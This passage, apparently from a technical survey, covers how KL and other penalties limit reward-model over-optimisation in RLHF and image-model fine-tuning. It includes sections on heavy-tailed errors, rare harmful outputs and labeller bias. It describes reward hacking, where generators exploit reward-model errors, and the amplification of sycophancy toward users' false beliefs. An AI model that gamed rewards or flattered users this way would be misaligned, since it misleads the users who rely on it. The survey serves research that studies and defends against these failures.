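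The divergence is the average of −log p over the data, up to a constant. Ye and colleagues replace this average with the ordinary training loss on the same data, so they don't have to compute any probability exactly.

The forward KL protects less well against reward-model error than the usual KL. If a generator moves 5% of its probability to images that never occur in the data, the forward KL is only −log 0.95, or about 0.05, while the usual KL is infinite. A reward model that overrates those images by 10 would inflate the mean reward by 0.5. The formula also does not depend on the reward model's training data, so its beta has no direct link to the reward model's error.

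In October 2026, Passaro and colleagues proposed a more general approach. They keep the squared velocity penalty and add a penalty on a distance between the generated and reference distributions, which they convert into a bonus or deduction for each image. For the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the image x receives lambda times

average distance from x to other generated images − average distance from x to reference images

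where they may first raise each distance to a power between 0 and 2. The first average rewards images that differ from the generator's other outputs, and the second penalises images that are far from the reference model's. They compute the distances on the image model's own compressed representation, with eight reference images per prompt, so they need no additional network.

For example, suppose the reference samples are the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and the generator has collapsed to always returning 1. Another sample at 1 gets 0 − 1 = −1, a sample at 0 gets 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and one at −1 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A sample at 3 is as far from the collapsed outputs as the one at −1, but it gets 2 − 3 = −1. So the generator gains by returning to parts of the reference distribution it no longer covers, but not by moving outside that distribution.

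Passaro and colleagues penalise the squared MMD, whereas the MMD error bound limits the inflation of the gain to B × MMD, where B measures how rough the reward error is. To match the slope of the bound, lambda would have to be B/(2 × MMD), which rises as the generator gets closer to the reference distribution. In the example, the squared MMD is 0.556, so lambda would be 0.2 if B were 0.3. Passaro and colleagues instead tune lambda together with beta.

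Their second penalty is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features from pretrained networks. With a single feature f, the addition to the reward is lambda times

−2 × (m_p − m_q) × f − (1 − s_q/s_p) × (f − m_p)²

where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, with p for the generator and q for the reference model. If the generator's standard deviation is half the reference model's, the second term becomes +(f − m_p)², a bonus for unusual images. If it is twice as large, the term becomes a deduction of half that size. Two distributions with the same means and covariances have a Fréchet distance of zero, however much they differ otherwise. The distance can therefore limit a reward error that is a weighted sum of the features, but not an arbitrary one.

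A third version rewards only differences between generated images, measured with DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar two images look to people. This encourages varied outputs without encouraging them to stay close to the reference model's.

Passaro and colleagues compared each version with the velocity penalty alone at its best setting, using three random seeds. To make the comparison fair, they used the first checkpoint where each run reached a score of 0.96. In the table, drift is the Fréchet distance from the reference model's images for the same prompt (lower is better), and diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt.

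| Penalty | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | text: drift | text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity gap only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The gains in drift are mostly 7% to 11%, and the DreamSim version raises diversity by 29% on GenEval. All versions remain less diverse than the reference model, which scores 0.302 and 0.258 on the two tasks. Raising beta could not achieve the same effect, because on GenEval the velocity penalty reached 0.96 with every seed only at beta = 2, and beta = 4 stopped at 0.94.

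These measurements concern drift and variety rather than true reward. Passaro and colleagues also report PickScore and ImageReward scores, which were about the same as with the velocity penalty alone. They leave both out of the comparison because these models score one image at a time and so cannot detect when a generator keeps producing the same picture.

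## Measuring the error and adjusting the penalty during training

Each of the penalty formulas requires an estimate of the reward model's error, either epsilon or the correlation r between learned and true reward. A developer can get this estimate from held-out labels before training starts, but may have to measure the error again and change the penalty as the generator moves away from the reference model.

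### Estimating epsilon and r

If the labels are numerical ratings, the simplest method is to have two people rate each held-out output independently. With s for the learned score and A and B for the two ratings,

epsilon² = average of (s − A) × (s − B)

If the raters' mistakes are independent and have mean zero, they average out of this product, leaving the reward model's squared error. With only one rating per output, the developer has to subtract the noise variance instead, and a small sample then gives a very uncertain estimate. In the earlier example, which gave an epsilon of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.35 with 500 ratings and from 0 to 0.44 with 50, if the errors are normally distributed.

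Rating noise also makes the correlation look too low. The developer corrects for this by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the correlation between the two raters. If the scores correlate 0.6 with single ratings and the raters correlate 0.5 with each other, the corrected correlation r is 0.6/√0.5 = 0.85. The factor √(1 − r²) in the formula for lambda is then 0.53. Without the correction, the factor would be 0.80, making the penalty about 50% too strong.

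Neither correction removes mistakes that raters share. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the input, and the researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A second labeller who uses the same shortcut will agree with the first. On four-way comparisons, where guessing gives 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries.

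Pairwise preferences give only a range for epsilon, and the developer has to assume a largest possible score gap to get the upper limit. If two people judge each pair, the same product formula gives the mean squared error of the predicted win probability. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1. The Bradley-Terry curve never rises by more than 0.25 per unit of score gap, so the error in the score gap is at least 0.4, and epsilon is at least 0.28 after removing each prompt's mean error. If no true or learned gap exceeds 2, the curve rises by at least 0.105 per unit, and epsilon is at most 0.67. The upper limit grows quickly if larger gaps are possible.

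### Reweighting old labels

The developer can use the identity E_p[e] = E_q[w × e] to estimate the mean error on the generator's outputs as the generator changes during training, without new labels. To do this, the developer multiplies each held-out error by the density ratio w of its output and averages the results.

The estimate becomes noisy because a few outputs with large ratios dominate it. If the size of the errors does not depend on w, n reweighted labels give about the same precision as n/C ordinary ones, where C is the coverage coefficient. For the best of 16 samples, C is 8.26, so 500 reweighted labels are equivalent to about 60 ordinary ones. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their mean rises from 0.022 to 0.064. The equivalent number falls to 10 for the best of 100 samples and to one for the best of 1,000. Reweighting therefore works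 best when the policy is close to the reference model, where over-optimisation is least likely.

The effective sample size shrinks faster for preference pairs because each pair contains two outputs, so its weight is the product of two density ratios. The effective sample size of n pairs is only n/C², which is about seven for 500 pairs at C = 8.26.

The usual check on reweighting can also fail. Developers often compute the effective sample size from the held-out weights, as (sum of w)² divided by the sum of w². Suppose the generator returns one output 20% of the time, the reference model returns it once in 10,000 samples, and the two models otherwise match. C is then about 400, so the effective sample size of 500 labels is about one. But a held-out set of 500 has a 95% chance of not containing that output, in which case all the weights are equal and the formula gives 500. Estimating C by averaging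 w over the generator's own outputs avoids this mistake, because that output makes up a fifth of them.

Developers can also use the weights to retrain the reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the existing comparisons towards the current generator, refit the reward model and continue training. They report that this required no additional labels and reached a higher final reward than ordinary PPO, which stagnated early. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another method that keeps adapting the reward model to the newest generator's responses during PPO, which also led to faster training and higher true reward. Both methods may reduce the error, but a developer still needs labels on the new outputs to measure the reduction.

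### Fresh labels

About 60 ratings of the generator's own outputs measure its mean error as precisely as 500 reweighted ratings when C = 8.26. Fresh ratings also measure how much the gain is inflated, while the chi-squared bound gives only the worst case. With epsilon = 0.3, that worst case is 0.81 for best-of-16 sampling. If fresh ratings of both models' outputs show an inflation of only 0.3, the developer can divide it by √(C − 1) = 2.69 and use the result, 0.11, in place of epsilon for generators close to this one. The lower figure is not a guarantee, since further training may exploit errors that this generator has not.

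Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh labels throughout some of their 2019 runs. They gathered three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point and retrained the reward model 19 times. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting generator 71% of the time over one trained only with labels on the original model's outputs. For two tasks about writing style, fresh labels made no clear difference, perhaps because those tasks needed few labels of any kind.

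*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that too little training between rounds of labelling wastes the information in the labels, while too much lets the generator reach outputs where the reward model is unreliable. It suggests tracking the KL distance or the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. It also notes that errors become hard to correct once the generator stops producing varied outputs, because labellers then have no better alternatives to choose.

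### Relabelling in rounds

*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a relabelling algorithm with a guarantee for diffusion models. In each round, the developer measures the true reward of some of the current generator's outputs and refits the reward model and its error bar g on all the data so far. The developer then fine-tunes the generator with two KL penalties, one for diverging from the original model, with weight alpha, and one for diverging from the previous round's generator, with weight alpha × (i − 1) in round i.

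This algorithm adds the error bar to the learned reward, whereas BRAID subtracts it. Overrating an output does little harm here, because the developer will measure that output in the next round and correct the reward model. A developer who plans no further measurements should subtract the error bar instead.

The growing second weight has a simple effect. Call the learned reward plus the error bar the optimistic reward. Working through the rounds one by one shows that the generator after round i is

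q(y) × exp(average optimistic reward over rounds 1 to i / alpha) / Z

The second penalty averages out fluctuations between successive reward models, while alpha alone sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

Uehara and colleagues prove that, on true reward minus alpha × KL, the generators of all the rounds together fall short of any target by an average of at most

2 × average of g over the generators' own outputs

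The optimistic reward is never below the true reward, so the target's optimistic value is at least its true value. Training maximises the optimistic value, which exceeds the generator's true value by at most 2g on average. The developer can compute this bound, but not BRAID's, which depends on g over the unknown target's outputs. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the bound shrinks roughly as d/√(number of rounds). The proof also works without the penalty for moving away from the previous round's generator, so the theorem doesn't justify including it.

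In the experiments, a model trained on a large dataset supplied the true reward. Each method could use up to 2,000 fluorescence measurements in the protein task and 15,360 aesthetic scores in the image task.

| Method | protein | images |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements on the original model's outputs | 3.66 | 7.22 |
| PPO with a KL penalty, using true rewards directly | 3.63 | 6.13 |
| Rounds, without g or the second penalty | 3.62 | 6.24 |
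| Rounds with both, g from last-layer features | 3.84 | 8.17 |
| Rounds with both, g from bootstrapping | 3.87 | 7.77 |

The simple version, which only relabels, did slightly worse on proteins, and clearly worse on images, than making all the measurements at the start. The full method did best on both tasks, but the simple version lacks both g and the second penalty, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

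### Controllers and caps

A developer without a budget for new labels can still adjust beta during training. Each update of Ziegler and colleagues' KL controller changes beta by a tenth of the relative gap between the divergence and its target, up to 2%. With a target of 6 nats, a divergence of 6.3 nats raises beta by 0.5%, while 9 nats and 20 nats both raise it by 2%. At 2% per update, beta takes 35 updates to double.

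Such a controller makes the outcome independent of the scale of the rewards, but it does not respond to the reward model's error. If new labels halve epsilon, the target stays the same unless the developer changes it. *ClaHF* (2026), a method for training text classifiers, still uses one, but Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes these controllers as mostly historical. A widely used training library has deleted its version, and developers have gone back to a small fixed beta or no KL term.

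In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed capping the proxy reward instead. Dai and colleagues later reimplemented the method for a single learned reward model. They first trained generators without a KL penalty and plotted the gold score against the proxy score to find the proxy score at which the gold score peaked. They then trained a new generator towards that score, with a multiplier between −1 and 1 that rises when the score is below the cap and falls when it is above.

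In the three-output example with the high output overrated by 1.5, the true reward peaks near beta = 1, so the cap would be a mean proxy reward of 1.575. The cap is not enough by itself, because a generator that returns the high output 79% of the time and the low one otherwise also has a proxy reward of 1.575, but its true reward is only 0.394, below the reference model's 0.500. Dai and colleagues therefore kept KL as the quantity to minimise. The exact solution is then the usual KL optimum at the beta that produces the capped score, so setting the cap is another way of choosing beta. Finding the peak requires a gold model or human evaluations, and the peak will be different for a retrained reward model.

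### Finite samples and a clipped KL

Controllers and caps both rely on averages over samples, and a few outputs with extreme density ratios can make the KL estimate jump. Developers often respond by clipping log w to between −tau and tau. Tang and colleagues bound the resulting gap between the objective a developer computes and the intended one, with the true reward and the exact KL. For n prompts with m responses each and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the sum of three errors:

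sampling error: (1 + 2 × beta × tau) × a

reward-shift error: epsilon × √C

clipping error: beta × average amount by which |log w| exceeds tau

Here a = √(log(4/delta)/(2n)) + √(log(4/delta)/(2nm)), and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − delta. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each, delta = 0.05, beta = 0.05 and tau = 10, the sampling error is 0.14. With epsilon = 0.1 and C = 8.26, the reward-shift error is 0.29, and more samples would not reduce it.

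Raising tau by one unit increases the sampling error by 2 × beta × a and reduces the clipping error by beta times the fraction of responses still clipped. These changes cancel when that fraction is 2a, so Tang and colleagues recommend clipping the most extreme 14% of responses in this example, and 1.4% with a hundred times as many prompts. They call this a heuristic when the developer picks tau from the same batch, because the theorem assumes tau is fixed in advance.

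Clipping can make the penalty less effective against over-optimisation. With beta = 0.05 and tau = 10, no output can lose more than 0.5, however rare it is under the reference model. If the reward model overrates a very rare output by more than 0.5, the clipped penalty may not stop the generator from returning it, even where the exact penalty would have.

Tang and colleagues recommend using as many prompts as possible, with one response each, if every response takes the same compute. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating another response, the best number of responses per prompt is 8^(2/3) = 4. This advice is for estimating the objective, not for training with algorithms such as GRPO, which need several responses per prompt. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints on the same samples raises the sampling error by about 36%.

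They give no formula for preference labels, but their bound supports labelling the current generator's outputs. If epsilon falls as 1/√n, it would take about eight times as many labels on the old outputs to match the effect of reducing C from 8.26 to 1.

### Resetting the reference model

Some developers loosen the penalty by periodically replacing the reference model with the current generator, as GARDO does for images. In theory, this only lowers beta. The first round ends at q × exp(r/beta), up to a normalising constant. The second round uses that result as its reference and multiplies it by exp(r/beta) again. After k rounds the optimum is q × exp(k × r/beta), the same as a single run with beta/k.

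In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that the two differ in practice. They trained summarisers of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the generator's summaries to the reference summaries in the dataset.

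| Generator | before | fixed reference | with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

An experiment with Pythia 1B compared resetting the reference at beta = 0.3 with keeping it fixed at beta = 0.06. The two runs should match after five resets, and their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering beta step by step while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resets.

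Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how training reaches its end point. After each reset, the proxy reward rises quickly and its gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the generator's parameters, becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the generator settles where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. At the same time, the reward model's error on the generator's current outputs falls, as measured by its Bradley-Terry loss on gold labels.

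The theory connects flatness to accuracy by assuming that similar outputs have similar true rewards. If the true reward can differ by at most 0.1 between two very similar outputs, but the reward model scores them more than 2 apart, the reward model must be wrong about that pair. If 10% of the generator's pairs are like this, the reward model's loss is at least 2 × (0.881 − 0.525)² × 0.1 = 0.025 above the best possible. The proof also assumes that outputs are continuous and normally distributed, which is not true of text. The proof covers only steep errors, so a generator could still settle in a broad region that the reward model overrates evenly.

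If flatness is what helps, a developer can train for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared gradient from the objective and drop the KL penalty. Each update requires computing the gradient twice, the second time after a tiny step along the first gradient. In one experiment, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses. The results below are win rates for instruction-following and test accuracy for grade-school maths, in per cent.

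| Training reward | generator | no penalty | KL | gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, instructions | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model, instructions | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge, maths | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge, maths | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Rule-based check, maths | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule-based check, maths | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

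The gradient penalty did best in every row, but the KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage in the maths runs because beta was not tuned. Resets did less well on instructions than on summaries, scoring 27.1% for the 1.5B generator and 49.2% for the 3B one, both below the KL penalty. In both further runs of the whole 1.5B pipeline, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty, and resets did best when the reward model was most accurate.

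These results weaken the case for using KL distance to gauge risk. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on the distance reached, but in the summarisation runs, longer rounds between resets gave more gold reward at a given distance. With a strong gradient penalty, the reward model became more accurate on the generator's outputs than it had been on the original model's, although the distance had grown. The error bounds remain valid because they bound the error for the worst generator at each distance. But a controller that holds every run at the same KL target will stop some too early and others too late. The size of the gradient is a useful additional signal that takes little compute to measure. It rose when the generator began to exploit the language-model judge, though it would not reveal a broad, flat error.

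### What current recipes do

Whether a language-model recipe keeps a KL term depends largely on where its reward comes from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still presents a KL term as typical for learned reward models. Lambert reports that open-instruct, an open-source training codebase, currently uses a fixed beta of 0.05.

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training on answers that a program can check. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, among those trained without it. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it in 2026 to speed up improvement. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models trained with the penalty, but Lambert lists it among those trained without one. Lambert and his co-workers tested a small KL penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. It made training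 collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set beta to zero.

The maths results above fit Lambert's explanation that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation. The KL penalty raised accuracy with a language-model judge, but lowered it or made no difference with a rule-based check.

Recipes that drop the KL term can still restrain training in other ways. Agents that use tools may take 20 or more turns per task, and the software that generates their responses can get out of sync with the model being updated. In TMax, training was stable below five turns and became less stable beyond ten. Newer recipes therefore limit the gap between the model that produced a response and the model now learning from it, often by ignoring tokens on which the two differ too much. This stabilises each update but, like PPO's limit, does not bound the total distance from the original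 model. A developer who uses such a recipe with a learned reward model has no KL term to which a coefficient based on epsilon or r could apply.

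## When the penalty fails

A developer can measure the reward model's error, derive the penalty coefficient from it, and still end up with a generator that is worse or has barely changed. This can happen because the chosen divergence cannot control the kind of error the reward model makes, because the labels hide the error, or because good outputs are too rare for training to find.

### Rare errors of enormous size

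The KL bound on inflated reward requires the error to have light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than exp(−t × x) as x grows, for every positive t. Financial returns are one example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

If the learned reward is heavy-tailed on the reference model's outputs, then for any reward level and any KL divergence above zero, some generator exceeds that level while staying within that divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove this first for distributions of numbers and then for language models. They also prove that the mean of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high learned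 reward while its true reward barely changes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof works by moving a little probability onto outputs with extreme errors. In the example below, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The table shows the effect of moving a total probability of 0.001 onto outputs with errors above a threshold and scaling down the probability of all other outputs.

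| errors above | reference probability | added to mean learned reward | KL (nats) | chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 | 0.013 | 10³ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1,500 | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1,500,000 | 0.054 | 10²¹ |

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare the outputs originally were. The outputs in the third row are a billion times rarer than those in the second and their errors are a thousand times larger, but the KL divergence is only 0.021 nats higher. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, moving the same probability onto errors above 1,000 would raise the KL divergence by about 500 nats and the mean error by only 1.

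Raising beta does not help. Even at beta = 100, the penalty for the generator in the second row is only 3.4, compared with a gain of 1,500. The usual formula for the optimum fails at every beta because the average of exp(r/beta) is infinite. For the same generator, a chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001 would be a billion.

Training would still have to find such outputs. A generator that starts from the reference model would need about 10¹⁸ samples to produce one error above a million, unless it got there gradually through smaller errors. Kwa and colleagues also point out that these generators are only one family that scores highly, and that training may well produce a generator outside that family.

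To see whether real reward models have such tails, they examined two open ones, a model based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. So did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for the highest-scoring token sequences found nothing extreme. A generator that returned the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

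This is reassuring but limited evidence. It concerns the scores, not the errors, and samples of this size reveal little about the far tail.

### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the mean true reward grows without limit as beta falls to zero. This seems to conflict with the decline in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors are not independent of the true reward.

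Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed but depends on the true reward. The true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The score is exact when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with standard deviation 2 inside it. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet almost every output with a very high score is a mediocre one with a large error. Kwa and colleagues state that the mean true reward of outputs above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It approaches 1 instead, because outputs near the top of the range need the least error to pass, but with either limit the mean does not keep growing.

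El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. In its heavy-tailed example, pushing the measure higher drives the expected value of the true goal to zero. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, the goal keeps growing even though its correlation with the measure falls towards zero among the highest scores. A low correlation among top-scoring outputs therefore does not prove that optimisation has stopped working.

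### Capping the reward or the divergence

The simplest defence against heavy tails is to cap the learned reward. With a cap of 10, shifting 0.001 of the probability onto the worst errors adds at most 0.01 to the mean reward. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards but warn against them where the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for its largest gains and losses.

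Another defence is to change the divergence. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence of order a, log E_q[wᵃ]/(a − 1). This divergence approaches KL as a falls to 1 and equals log C at a = 2, where C is the coverage coefficient. They consider rewards that exceed t with a probability of roughly exp(−t^θ), which makes the rewards heavy-tailed when θ is below 1. They prove that a cap on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also caps the gain in learned reward. The limit on the gain grows roughly as the divergence to the power 1/θ.

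The 1/t³ tail in the example is heavier than any their theorem covers. The ordinary chi-squared bound still applies to it because the mean squared error is finite. That bound would fail for a tail of 1/t^1.5, because epsilon would be infinite. A generator could then move one millionth of its probability onto errors above 10⁸ and add 300 to its mean learned reward, with a chi-squared divergence of only 1.

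Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a cap on the divergence, but in their experiments they subtract a fixed multiple of the divergence from the reward. This difference matters a lot when the tails are heavy. At an error threshold of a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(10¹²), or about 28. With a coefficient of 1, the penalty subtracts only about 28 from a gain of 1,500, so the generator's penalised reward still rises. A developer who expects heavy tails should cap the Rényi divergence or penalise chi-squared itself, without the logarithm.

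Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, a small proxy reward model and a stronger reward model as the gold model. They created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and mostly levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The pattern was similar in another test, where the heavy tails came from the reward model's own weaknesses.

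The coefficient was 1 in every run, which disadvantages KL because a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than KL, so the same coefficient gives a penalty at least as strong. Raising scores to the eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, which makes any fixed penalty much weaker relative to the reward. The experiments show that a KL coefficient can become far too small when tails grow heavier, but they don't show that KL with a well-tuned coefficient would have done worse than Rényi.

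Best-of-n sampling is safer here because it can only return outputs it has drawn. With the 1/t³ tail, the largest error among 1,000 samples averages about 13.5. Reaching an error of a million would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples.

### Low average error, high regret

A reward-model error can do damage without being enormous if it is rare enough to go unnoticed. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a small average error guarantees a good generator. They measure the outcome by regret, which is 0 for the best achievable true reward and 1 for the worst. Reward-model error is the average absolute gap between learned and true reward, divided by the range of the true reward. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with error below a chosen level leads to a generator with regret below a chosen level.

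If every possible output has some probability of appearing in the training data, a small enough average reward-model error guarantees low regret. A similar theorem for penalised training guarantees that the generator beats the reference model, unless the reference model already maximises the penalised true reward.

The reward model's average error must be very small to keep regret within the allowed level. For a single prompt, the limit on this error is roughly the probability of the rarest output times the allowed regret. If the rarest output appears once in a million samples and the allowed regret is 0.1, the average error must be below about one ten-millionth of the reward range. Fluri and colleagues prove that this requirement is tight to within a factor of √2.

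If the developer fixes the allowed error in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only outputs that are rare in the data, because a reward model can badly overrate those outputs while its average error stays small. With a penalty, the outputs must be rarer for this to happen, but it still can. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the data are unsafe whenever every prompt has some bad response that is unlikely enough under the reference model.

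A small example shows why the KL penalty fails here. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request. Refusing has a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores it correctly. The harmful answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model overrates it. The table gives the reward-model score for the harmful answer at which the trained generator returns that answer 99% of the time, with beta = 0.1.

| reference probability of the harmful answer | score needed | average absolute error | root-mean-square error |
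|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.92 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.38 | 0.00024 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 3.30 | 0.00000003 | 0.0003 |

The score needed grows only logarithmically with rarity, while its contribution to the average error shrinks almost in proportion to the probability. Both error measures therefore approach zero while the regret stays at 0.99.

Better data collection may not solve this. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot that could give harmful answers in many styles, for instance in different languages or with every space replaced by a cat emoji. If there are 100 such styles, at least one makes up no more than 1% of any dataset. No data distribution is safe when the number of non-overlapping bad policies is at least 1 divided by the allowed error.

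All of these are worst-case results. They show that a bad reward model with low average error exists, but not that training would produce it. A neural network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in fifty languages will probably penalise them in a fifty-first. Fluri and colleagues accept that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and call their results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. They also derive an exact test for safety without a penalty, but it requires knowing the true reward.

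The chi-squared bound partly solves this problem. In the second row, epsilon is 0.024. If the developer subtracts epsilon × √C from the proxy reward, refusing scores 0.976 and the mostly harmful generator scores only 0.01, so the trained model still refuses.

But the developer has to know epsilon, and a held-out set of 500 outputs would usually miss this harmful answer and give a measured error of zero. It is safer to use an upper limit on epsilon. If 500 labels reveal no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If no error can exceed 2.4, for instance because the developer caps the scores, epsilon could be as high as 2.4 × √0.006 = 0.19. This limit is eight times the true value in this example, but using it protects against this failure.

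Another possible solution is to correct the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it stops overrating unfamiliar responses. Generators trained with the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic version did better without the penalty. This suggests that the correction removed much of the error that the penalty had guarded against, at least on the responses that training reached.

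### Mistakes that the labellers share

More labels would eventually expose a rare error, but not an error that the labellers themselves make. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies one such error, their tendency to prefer answers that agree with a user's false belief.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly scores agreement higher than correction by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. After KL-penalised training, the generator agrees 27% of the time at beta = 1 and 94% of the time at beta = 0.1. Even at beta = 10, the rate rises slightly, to 20.7%.

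Held-out comparisons would not reveal the labellers' bias toward agreement. The reward model predicts that labellers will prefer agreement 60% of the time, and new labellers with the same bias do. The measured error is therefore zero, so every formula based on it sets the penalty to zero, and the generator then agrees every time. Collecting more labels makes the problem worse because it lowers the estimated error and, with it, the recommended penalty weight, beta. Ensembles trained on these labels also learn the bias.

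Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. The change in how often the generator agrees is

p × (1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z

where p is the reference model's rate of agreement, and m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(r/beta) over its agreeing and correcting answers. A model that almost never agrees with false claims has a p near zero, so training barely changes it. Under weak optimisation, the sign depends only on which group has the higher mean score. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse it.

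They also trace the mean scores back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the labellers' preferences, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher mean score exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them are positive. This average can be negative even when labellers favour agreement in most pairs. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the correcting answers get the higher mean score.

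Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced agreeing answers more often on those questions and less often on the rest. They had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the share might be different for answers that a model gives without such instructions.

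Developers cannot detect a bias that labellers share by checking whether the labellers agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that such a bias may come from shared working conditions. Developers need evidence from outside the labelling process, such as questions with known answers. The test by Shapira and colleagues provides such evidence for factual claims, but tone and helpfulness have no equally clear standard.

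Once a developer knows about a bias, the best remedy is a penalty on that specific behaviour. Shapira and colleagues subtract

beta × log(m1/m0)

from the score of every agreeing answer whenever this amount is positive. They prove that this keeps agreement at the reference model's rate and otherwise changes the trained generator as little as possible, as measured by KL. In the example the penalty is 0.405, which cancels the bias exactly. A larger general beta would also reduce agreement, but it would give up useful improvements too. They have not tested their formula in training, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the generator might learn to exploit in turn.

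### A reference model that rarely produces good outputs

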